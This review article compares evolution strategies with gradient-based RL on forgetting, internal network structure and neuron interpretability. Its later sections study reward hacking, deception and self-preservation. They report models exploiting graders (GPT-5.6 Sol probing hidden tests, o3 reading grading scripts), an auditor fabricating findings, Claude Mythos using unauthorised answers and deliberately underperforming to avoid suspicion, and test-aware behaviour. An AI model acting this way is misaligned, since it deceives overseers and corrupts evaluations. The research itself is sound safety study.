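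Ba and colleagues found little forgetting despite heavy drift. They argue that the earlier result came from overfitting, meaning that the model adapted too closely to its small training set of 200 examples. Their own runs used larger datasets. In the three models trained on GSM8K, ES changed average single-attempt accuracy on the five tasks outside the training data by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points. GRPO did slightly better, raising it by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Over 32 attempts, the average rose under ES and fell under GRPO in all three models.

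These results show that ES doesn't necessarily cause severe forgetting, but they don't show that overfitting caused the forgetting in the earlier study, because Ba and colleagues changed the training task and the tests as well as the amount of data. Pass@32 is also a lenient measure of forgetting, since a model that now succeeds once in 32 attempts still counts as having the skill, even though it would usually fail a user who asks once.

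Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) ran a more decisive test in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. They kept the training set at 200 Countdown puzzles and changed only the population size. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

| Mutants per step | Countdown | HellaSwag | Average of six earlier skills |
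|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 (0.3) | −8.2 (9.0) | −5.2 (4.7) |
| 128 | +48.6 (0.9) | +0.5 (2.0) | −0.6 (1.9) |
| 256 | +48.4 (1.1) | +0.1 (1.7) | +0.3 (1.8) |

The average loss disappeared with more mutants, even though the training set was just as small, so overfitting to 200 examples can't be the main cause. Random drift fits the result much better, since drift shrinks as the population grows. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because there were only three runs and results varied widely at 30 mutants.

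Drift also explains why lost skills can return, since a random walk can move a model's weights away from what a skill needs and later back. In one run by Schweighofer and colleagues, accuracy on HellaSwag fell by 8% over the first 300 steps, then recovered fully by the end. Abdi and colleagues saw a steady decline instead, but they followed one earlier skill in one model.

Forgetting also depends on the training task. When Schweighofer and colleagues trained models on GSM8K or on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, ES caused no marked forgetting on average. Models trained on ProofWriter with GRPO lost considerable accuracy, mostly on GSM8K. Across their tasks and models, the median change in earlier skills was −2.5 points for ES with 30 mutants and +0.3 for GRPO, and both methods had some large gains and losses.

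Evolving a language model with ES therefore risks forgetting when the population is small, but forgetting is not inevitable. Schweighofer and colleagues also reduced it without a larger population, by pulling the weights slightly back toward their original values at every step. They report that this works about as well as a large population and takes much less compute.

In the comparison by Hayes and colleagues, RL made models lose the ability to solve some problems similar to the training data, because it concentrated their output on fewer answers. ES with few mutants instead mainly damages unrelated skills, through drift.

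### How far the agreement goes

Models tuned with ES and GRPO are most alike in their scores, at least on a single attempt. They also learn the same broad behaviour, such as solving the puzzles or shortening their answers. They are less alike in how often they give each possible answer, so a GRPO model may almost always show a habit that an ES model shows only occasionally. The accuracy comparisons don't show whether the two models work out their answers in the same way.

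Park and colleagues provide some evidence on new situations. They trained models to judge their own knowledge, then tested them with a prompt not used in training that told them to write "I don't know" when unsure. They measured how often a model's accuracy, its stated knowledge and its behaviour under the new prompt all agreed.

| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 31.5 | 28.5 | 33.8 | 45.9 |
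| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.9 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 59.7 |

GRPO and ES moved the larger model in the same direction, but ES moved it more than twice as far. PPO and GRPO made little difference on the smaller model. On the larger model, their results differed by more than 10 points, so the choice of algorithm also matters among gradient-based methods.

Qiu, Hayes, Schweighofer and Park all published their results with Cognizant AI Lab, which develops evolution strategies (ES) for language models. Ba and colleagues, who work elsewhere, confirm the finding about varied answers, which makes it the best-supported difference between the two methods. The claim that ES resists reward hacking has much weaker support because it is based on one model, one reward and two training questions.

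## Do networks with the same output have the same internal structure?

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it in very different ways. The comparisons of ES and GRPO could not settle whether this happens in language models, because nobody can test a language model on every input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that each draw a single picture and are small enough to test on every input. An evolved network and a gradient-trained one drew the same skull, but only the evolved network's neurons were well organised. However, that network came from an unusual kind of evolution, and later experiments suggest that mutation and selection alone did not produce this organisation.

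### Breeding pictures

The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program used a version of NEAT to mutate the networks that generated those pictures, combining them if the user had chosen several, and then showed the user the next 15. Users could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. Nobody set a target, so a user whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could start selecting for teapots.

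A separate small network draws each picture. It takes in the position of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it for every pixel produces the picture. Its neurons apply various functions, including sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so a single neuron that applies one to the horizontal position produces a pattern with matching left and right sides. Later neurons that use this pattern can also produce symmetric patterns. Researchers can also display any hidden neuron's activity across all the pixels as a picture.

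Kumar and colleagues wanted gradient descent to draw the same skull with the same kind of network. On the irregular wiring that NEAT had grown, it failed in all three attempts. They therefore rewrote the evolved network in the standard layered form, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the layer before:

1. They sorted the neurons into layers according to the order in which the network computes them.
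2. They replaced each connection that skipped layers with a chain of neurons that pass a value on unchanged. A connection from layer 2 to layer 7, for example, now runs through layers 3, 4, 5 and 6.
3. They copied the evolved weights into the new network, which then computed exactly what the old one had.

Next, they gave a second copy of the layered network random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the colour of all 65,536 pixels. The evolved solution was one of the possible settings of these weights, so limited network capacity could not explain a difference between the results.

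### Inside the skull

The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their hidden neurons look quite different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Some neurons show the overall shape of the skull, and others show the eyes, nose or mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the gradient-trained network, the neurons show disorderly fine detail, much of which looks little like a skull, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

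Kumar and colleagues also ran what they call weight sweeps, varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth and changing another makes it wink, whereas changing a weight in the gradient-trained network distorts the skull with no recognisable pattern. They tried to choose sweeps that were typical but showed each network at its best, and they published all the rest.

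Networks that produce images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem and left the rest of the image alone, whereas weights that changed the apple's size in the gradient-trained network also changed its stem.

However, a network could represent "eye" and "mouth" as combinations of neurons, in which case each neuron would look messy even though the computation was orderly. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for the combinations of neurons that explain most of the variation in each layer. In the gradient-trained network, these were slightly better organised than single neurons but still far less organised than the evolved network. When the researchers varied random combinations of weights, the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and the gradient-trained one still became distorted. Networks with a standard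 activation function in every neuron gave similar results.

These checks make a hidden order unlikely, though they can't exclude every way of recombining the neurons. Three pictures are also a small sample, picked from thousands because they were striking. But the contrast held up in *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), in which a team that includes two of the original authors trained a new network on the butterfly and found the same disorder.

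### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call the internal structure of the gradient-trained skull network a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one idea with several separate mechanisms, such as one for each side of a face. "Entangled" means features that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour also changes the leaves in the background. In a unified factored representation, each idea has one mechanism, and independent ideas stay separate.

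For example, the table shows three networks that compute the V-shaped function y = |x|. In the table, max(x, 0) means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we train each network by gradient descent on positive values of x only, adjusting only the weights k, a, b, p and q, until the right side of the V has a slope of 1.2.

| Structure | Formula | Starting weights | Steepness of the left side after training |
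|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | k × (max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0)) | k = 1 | 1.2 |
| Fractured | a × max(x, 0) + b × max(−x, 0) | a = 1, b = 1 | 1.0 |
| Entangled | p × max(x, 0) − q × x | p = 2, q = 1 | 0.9 |

All three networks start with the same output for every x. After further training, the unified network still outputs a symmetrical V, while the fractured one changes only on the side it was trained on. In the entangled network, q affects both sides, so making the right side steeper makes the left side flatter. Networks with the same output can therefore behave differently after further training.

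Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with the same V-shaped function and with pictures. They repeatedly trained each network on one part of its input, toward a variation of the original pattern and back, then checked how well it still reproduced the rest. Unified networks forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch by gradient descent. For the V, they had built the unified networks by hand, and fresh networks trained to copy a unified structure also forgot less. The benefit therefore seems to come from the structure, regardless of how it was produced.

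The test favours unified networks because the variations suited how those networks were organised. Lehman and Stanley expect unsuitable or overly large changes to break the structure and cause forgetting. The test is also better at detecting entanglement than fracture. The fractured network in the table would pass it, since training on the right side never changes b.

### Which difference mattered?

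The evolved and gradient-trained skull networks differed in at least four ways besides their structure. The evolved network was produced by mutation, not gradients. People chose its ancestors by taste, while the gradient-trained network had a fixed target. NEAT grew the evolved network's wiring. The evolved network also acquired its features in a particular order, with symmetry appearing between the 20th and 36th steps of its ancestry, then something like a face, and only later a skull.

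The most direct test of whether mutation was responsible is to evolve networks toward a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks toward existing Picbreeder pictures with no people involved. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original networks. Size is only an indirect sign of disorder, but Kumar and colleagues conclude that the lack of a fixed goal may matter more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent. They expect evolutionary methods to produce fractured, entangled networks too when optimising for a single fixed objective.

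Other evolved networks support the view that evolution alone does not ensure an orderly internal structure. In the Atari games, evolution produced less regular image filters than gradient descent did. But when the task is simple, a fixed goal need not lead to a network that is larger than necessary. NEAT evolved its pole balancer for a fixed score, and the network needed only one hidden neuron.

The choice of target also made the comparison uneven. The skull was the output of a small, orderly evolved network, which never had a target to match. Gradient descent had to reproduce that image, including the slight differences between the skull's two sides. A picture from outside Picbreeder, such as a drawing, would be a fairer target for both methods.

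#### Wiring and duplicate neurons

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the role of wiring. They kept the evolved wiring pattern in its layered form, gave the other weights new random values and trained them by gradient descent. With suitable settings, the neurons became partly organised, and many of their patterns were symmetrical. This result was fragile, and training never recovered the original evolved solution. The evolved wiring seems to explain only some of the difference.

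Do and colleagues also started from a dense, disordered network and looked for neurons in the same layer with nearly identical patterns. They removed one neuron from each pair, trained the network further and repeated the process. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining patterns were clearer and more symmetrical. The disordered network therefore contained a lot of duplication, as the idea of fracture predicts.

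The result depended on which weights were removed. Do and colleagues scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and asking an image-reading AI model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Removing similar neurons always gave a score above zero, while three standard pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights left. The measure is crude, since a weight that does nothing would pass, but a general tolerance for damage would probably have raised the other methods' scores too. Scores also depended on the number of layers, peaking at a particular depth for each picture and falling quickly on either side.

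#### A penalty for disorder

Sheppard and colleagues kept gradient descent and a fixed target but changed what the network was trained to minimise. A second network compresses each neuron's pattern of 65,536 values into two numbers, then rebuilds the pattern from them. The main network is penalised for errors in the rebuilt pattern as well as errors in the butterfly. Simple, regular patterns can be rebuilt more accurately, so the penalty favours them.

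With this penalty, gradient descent produced neurons that were visibly more regular and more often symmetrical. Sheppard and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. The results depended on the random starting weights, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. One of their networks also had many neurons with redundant patterns, so a penalty can make neurons regular without making the network unified.

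Networks trained by gradient descent can also become orderly without such a penalty if they train for long enough. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. Here, x/y is the whole number from 0 to 96 that gives x when multiplied by y, after subtracting any multiples of 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 more than 97. In one run, the transformer solved nearly all the training problems within 1,000 steps but almost none of the unseen ones for tens of thousands more. It solved 99% of the unseen problems after about 79,000 steps, and over that time the patterns in its neurons gradually became regular. This training included weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. Adding the penalty to the network's attention weights cut the median time to reach 99% from 98,000 steps to 8,000.

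This example involves no evolution. The same network had nearly the same training score at 1,000 steps as at 79,000, but its internal structure was different and its results on new problems were very different. So gradient descent does not inevitably produce the disorder seen in the skull network. How long training lasts and what else it rewards can matter as much as the search method.

#### Human taste and the order of discovery

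These experiments do not separate the effect of human taste from the effect of the order in which features appeared. The two are closely linked in Picbreeder, because users saw 15 mutants at a time and could judge a network by its offspring. A user had more reason to continue with a face whose mutants winked or opened their mouths than with one whose mutants were mostly smeared. Users were therefore selecting, probably without meaning to, for networks in which small changes have meaningful effects.

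ES with large mutations also favours networks according to how their mutants perform. But if the target image were a skull, it would favour a network whose mutants all drew the same skull and penalise one whose mutants drew the skull winking. Evolved robots and language models have therefore normally not been selected for the kind of variety that Picbreeder users rewarded.

Researchers could easily test the order of discovery on its own by using gradient descent to train a network on the skull's ancestors in the order users found them. If the network's neurons became orderly, the curriculum would be enough without mutation or selection by people. If they stayed disordered, selection on the mutants would become the more likely cause.

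### Are large language models disordered too?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured and entangled as well. Their clearest example is GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This would make sense if GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for adding different things. GPT-4 got such sums right, but they note that it may have acquired either one general mechanism or just enough special-purpose ones to cover every case. Researchers can't tell which from correct answers alone, so they have to look inside the models.

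Recent studies of individual neurons have found more order than many researchers expected. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata studied neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary and depend on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job.

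Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network that had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, even though the network's size and training data stayed the same. Both versions learned by gradient descent, so the architecture made the difference in this case.

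A neuron can appear to mix unrelated concepts if one considers only what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

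*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, likewise reports that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or dominant function, though some are mixed. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features extracted by a separately trained network.

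Some researchers doubt the optimistic reading. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. The optimistic and skeptical positions are partly compatible, because one can know what each neuron does without knowing how millions of them work together.

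### A neuron with one job can still be a copy

The neuron studies are evidence against the most obvious form of entanglement, in which one neuron serves several unrelated purposes, but they do not directly measure fracture. Suppose a model had one neuron for adding up stationery and another for adding up animals. Each neuron would count as clean because it has a single clear function, but the model would be fractured because one mechanism could have done both. A skull network with separate neurons for the left and right eyes would raise the same problem.

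They also cover only part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by entanglement. Two neurons can each have a single function while the neurons they feed into mix their signals, so that training one feature disturbs the other. Weight sweeps or further training could detect this, but counting each neuron's functions would not.

Shone and Dunlap come closest to testing for duplication. They found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and that making it get the fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This apparent redundancy may not be duplication, because the paths may use different clues. A model could arrive at "Paris" from "capital of France" and from "Eiffel Tower" without computing anything twice.

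The number of neurons a network needs is also ambiguous evidence about its internal structure. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The extra neurons could be more specialized, or they could be near-copies of other neurons.

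Disabling a mechanism would be a better test of fracture. Researchers could find the neurons a model uses to add up pens, switch them off, and ask it to add up chickens. If it failed, it probably used one mechanism for both. If it could still add up chickens, it had a second one. The same test would work on an evolved network.

For now, researchers would learn little about ES and GRPO in language models from such a test unless they also ran it on the original pretrained model. Both methods start from that model and inherit its neurons, including any duplicates.

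### Do costs and changing goals make networks modular?

Modularity is easier to compare across methods because researchers can measure it from the wiring. A modular network has groups of neurons with many connections within each group and few between groups. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson found that networks evolved for performance alone did not become modular, but networks did when connections were also penalized.

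In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which applies a similar penalty under gradient descent. Each neuron has a position in space, and the training loss penalizes longer connections more. On simple tasks, such as computing formulas with separate parts, the trained networks developed visible modules. This finding passes the shared-cause test, since the penalty produces modules whether the search uses mutations or gradients.

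But a modular network is not necessarily unified. If both halves of an image need the same analysis, a network with a separate module for each half is modular but fractured. A penalty on connections might even encourage this, because a shared module needs connections to both halves. The pruning results of Do and colleagues also suggest that having fewer connections is not enough, and that it matters which ones remain.

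The effect of changing goals is less certain to transfer to gradient-trained networks. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that evolved networks became modular when the goal kept switching between tasks built from the same smaller problems. In a population, networks that adapt quickly after each switch leave more descendants, and modular networks can adapt by changing only a few connections. Ordinary gradient descent has no such competition, and each step reduces the current error whether or not it makes the next switch easier. Changing goals alone may therefore have a weaker effect.

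Developers can add the missing pressure to adapt by training a network to be good at later learning. Lehman and Stanley cite one such method, OML, which produces networks that forget less. To find out whether modularity depends on evolution or only on a reward for adapting quickly, researchers could apply the same switching goals to an evolving population, to plain gradient descent and to a method like OML.

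## Which findings about exploits, deception and self-preservation carry over?

Exploits, deception and self-preservation are easier to compare across methods than internal structure is, because they show in behaviour. Exploits of a flawed score carry over to gradient-trained networks because the flaw is in the score, which both methods optimize. Deceptive signalling should carry over where agents gain from each other's mistakes. A drive to survive for its own sake evolves in simulated worlds where only survivors leave copies, a condition that neither gradient training nor most neuroevolution imposes.

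### Exploits of the scoring rule

The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes real cases like the toppling robot used earlier as an example of a flawed score. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from blocks, together with the small neural networks that moved them. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like crawling, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to get further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before the program measured its speed.

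Correcting a score can create another exploit. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump and scored the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. This time, some creatures had a heavy "head" on a long pole. Without jumping, they scored nearly ten times as high as before by kicking the foot of the pole off the ground and swinging it upward while falling head first.

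Gradient descent would also reinforce toppling, but only if the robot could topple far enough to raise its score. Sims and Krcah evolved bodies as well as networks, but an RL method that trains only the network of a short robot can't make the robot taller. It could therefore miss this exploit even though the score has the same flaw.

GenProg, which evolves repairs to faulty programs without using a neural network, is a closer match to today's coding agents. It breeds from the programs that pass the most tests. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tested only whether the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some target files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program full marks.

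Whether training reinforces such a trick depends on which programs' scores it raises. Suppose GRPO samples eight programs, and one deletes the target files to get full marks. If each program runs in its own folder, only the cheat gets full marks. Its standardised score is +2.65, and GRPO makes it more likely. If all eight share a folder and the deletion gives every program full marks, the scores are equal and provide GRPO with no training signal. A genetic algorithm would likewise be no more likely to select the program that deleted the files than any of the others.

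Language models trained with RL now exploit their tests in similar ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. On one of METR's agent set-ups, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. Some versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved partway through RL, often searched for the grading script and read it. They did so in up to a third of samples on tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal interest in the grader.

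The shared cause makes exploits likely under both methods, but it doesn't determine which ones will appear in a given run. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an early form of ES to train networks with 1.7 million weights on eight Atari games. At each step, their program scored 798 mutants and moved the network to a weighted average of the best 50. In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. Because of a bug, the game didn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, compared with a previous best of about 24,000.

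The bug is in the game, so a gradient-trained agent could score just as many points from it. But it is hard to trigger, and even the network that had learned the trick got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their opening moves. Two further training runs on Q\*bert averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points. In three runs of the ES version by Salimans and colleagues, the best average was 12,775. With so few runs, luck could explain which method found the bug.

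### High scores from the wrong rule

Some exploits depend on a pattern in the training situations, so the behaviour looks correct as long as the pattern lasts. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who wanted to evolve networks that learn during their lives which objects are safe to eat. They randomly chose which objects were safe and which were poisonous in each generation, so that networks could not inherit the answer. Networks with hardly any connections still did very well, while ignoring most of what they could sense.

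These networks exploited the fact that food and poison always alternated. They only had to treat each object as the opposite of the previous one. The researchers removed this shortcut by presenting the objects in random order.

Gradient-trained networks make the same kind of mistake. Højmark and colleagues cite an RL agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, and a network for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. In all three cases, the cause was training data or an environment in which an easier rule scored nearly as well as the intended one. This finding therefore passes the shared-cause test. It concerns behaviour in new situations, since an agent that runs right will do badly if someone moves the coin.

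### Robots that misled their rivals

The best-known example of evolved deception comes from experiments by Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and others, which Lehman and colleagues summarise. Small two-wheeled robots earned points for finding food and avoiding poison. Large red lights marked both, and a robot could tell food from poison only up close. Each robot also had a blue light that the others could see. Under conditions expected to favour altruism, the robots evolved to signal to others where the food was, for example by lighting up once they reached it.

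In some cases, when robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up at the poison instead. In other experiments that favoured competition, the researchers expected the robots to stop using their lights. Some still lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where their rivals couldn't see the light. The evidence for this hiding is a personal communication with no figures for how often it happened.

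An example with invented figures shows how far the reward can explain such behaviour. Robot A earns 10 points whatever it does with its light. Robot B earns 8 points if A lights up at the food, 5 if A stays dark, and 2 if A lights up at the poison. The table gives A's reward under three rules.

| What A's reward counts | Light at the food | No light | Light at the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
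| A's and B's points added together | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| A's points minus B's | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Any method that maximises A's points minus B's will favour the misleading signal, whether it uses mutation or gradients. Two-player zero-sum games have this kind of reward, so RL agents trained on them should learn to mislead an opponent who responds to their signals.

Evolution can also create the conflict when the researcher counts only each robot's own points. A genetic algorithm breeds from the top scorers, so if A and B compete for one place in the next generation, A gains when B does badly. PPO applied to A's own points would not create this incentive, since A earns 10 in every case. This part of the pressure comes from competition for reproduction, so gradient training should not produce it.

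How much a robot gains by misleading others depends on which robots it meets and how many it competes with. If it shares an arena with nine others but competes with 999 for a place in the next generation, it gains little by misleading the nine. Misleading them also harms copies of its own genes if they are close relatives.

GRPO also compares answers with one another, but it normally doesn't create the same conflict, because the answers to a question don't interact and one can't raise its standing by misleading another. The exception is a shared workspace, where an agent that damaged the others' files would gain from their failure.

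In current RL on language models, deception is more likely to target the grader. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, then for correctly handling a behaviour they had planted. The auditor hacked both rewards, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established.

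The robots' and the auditor's scores both depended on what someone else concluded, so a false signal could raise the score as much as a true one. Rosu and Wang reduced the problem by changing the reward. A judge compared two investigations of the same model, and half of each training batch covered models with nothing planted in them. The auditor then became better at its task and almost never raised a false alarm. Its earlier false reports therefore do not show that RL must produce a fixed disposition to deceive.

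### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Digital organisms can also evolve to pass a test without changing what they do elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues report a case from Charles Ofria, who worked with computer programs that copied themselves and could do so faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how the programs coped with harmful mutations, without improvements in copying speed confusing the result. So his system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

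Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test. Outside the test, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because the organisms had begun to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability q has a 1 − q chance of not performing it during the test, and later gets the benefit a fraction q of the time. In a simplified version, its success is proportional to q × (1 − q), which peaks at 0.25 when q = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when q = 0.1 or q = 0.9. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and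 deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors, which left no separate test for organisms to recognise.

The first trick arose because faster copying was an advantage outside the test and the test could be identified from the inputs. Both conditions can also occur in gradient training. Suppose developers penalise a shortcut in test episodes that a model can recognise, while other episodes reward it. RL will then make the shortcut less likely when the test's cues are present and more likely when they are absent. The organisms had no concept of a tester, and a network likewise needs no intention to deceive for this to happen.

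The random strategy is less likely to carry over. In ordinary RL, penalties and rewards add up. If 10% of episodes are tests with a penalty of 5 for the shortcut, and the shortcut earns 1 in the rest, a model that takes the shortcut with probability q has an expected reward of q × (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.4q, which is highest when it always takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 10, the expected reward is −0.1q, and the best choice is never to take it. Taking the shortcut at random half the time is never best. It was best for Ofria's organisms because a failed test wiped out every later benefit. An RL task that ended as soon as an agent failed an early test could reward the same hedging, so the difference comes from the rule about failure, not from the use of gradients.

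There is some evidence that language models behave differently when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a version of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite an earlier experiment in which training against bad behaviour carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

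A language model can recognise a test without being selected to do so, because its training data includes descriptions of tests. It may also recognise a test it has not seen before. The digital organisms had to evolve their response to one fixed set of inputs, and random inputs were enough to defeat it. The evolved case therefore probably understates how hard it is to prevent a language model from recognising a test.

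### Survival as a condition and survival as a means

In digital worlds without a fitness function, a program that disappears before copying itself leaves no descendants, so any tendency that keeps a program going long enough to be copied will spread. This form of self-preservation follows from the set-up, but selection need not favour self-preservation in general. Ofria's organisms stopped copying themselves when they met certain inputs, which protected their lineage from one specific danger.

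In neuroevolution with a fitness function, by contrast, the program copies a network because it scored well, even if the robot it controlled was wrecked at the end of the episode. Survival within the episode matters only if it affects the score.

In another solution that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found for Q\*bert, the agent collected some points and then stopped progressing through the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, and the agent kept repeating this. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the points for the kill were enough to earn an extra life. Lehman and colleagues state that a bug kept the game from counting the agent's death. In both accounts, the agent killed itself repeatedly because doing so raised its score.

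This was possible because Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue after the agent lost a life, so that it could learn strategies that span several lives. If they had ended the episode at the first death, the agent would have earned no points after the jump.

Gradient-trained agents can be just as bad at self-preservation as evolved ones. In Seaquest, both A2C agents and evolved agents let their oxygen run out. But ES robots that got a bonus for staying upright often avoided falling by not walking at all. Whether evolved agents avoided dying or falling thus depended on what earned points.

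A general drive to survive therefore fails the shared-cause test, for most neuroevolution as well as for gradient training, if the evidence for it comes from worlds in which agents must survive to leave copies. Survival as a means to finishing a task can carry over. As the earlier calculation showed, preventing a shutdown can raise an agent's chance of finishing a task, and both RL and ES would then reinforce it. This prediction applies to tasks in which shutdown is possible and counts as failure, and the agent can prevent it, so a model that only answers arithmetic questions has no opportunity to learn this behavior.

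Højmark and colleagues describe another route, so far mainly theoretical. A model that already has some goal might pursue high reward so that training won't change the goal. It would then be preserving its weights, or the goals stored in them, beyond the end of any episode. We can learn nothing about this from small evolved controllers, because they have no representation of their own training. A high score wouldn't reveal such a model either, since it would behave just as its graders wished for as long as they could modify it.

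Traits can also last through training without any such plan. If nearly every answer shows a trait, training has almost no variation to act on, and the trait stays. This follows from the Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues apply to RL. A model that picked up a tendency to avoid being switched off from its training text could keep it in this way, without the tendency helping or hurting its scores.

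### A direct measurement of reward-seeking

The evolved Q\*bert agent exploited its score without having a concept of a score. A language model, by contrast, may be able to predict what its grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Such a model can be hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, it acts just like a model whose goal is to help its users.

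Their method changes the model's beliefs and watches what happens:

1. An AI model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. For instance, the grader likes double quotation marks in program code and users like single ones.
2. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
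3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers measure how much more often the model follows a preference when it belongs to the grader.

The documents have to describe a grader whose preference conflicts with someone else's. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that others shared it, so a model that wrote double quotation marks could have been trying to please its users. The researchers also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may see such a prompt as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want.

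The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with freely available weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3 saved during an RL run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it broke the promise.

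| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40 | 24 | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87 | 9 | 78 points |

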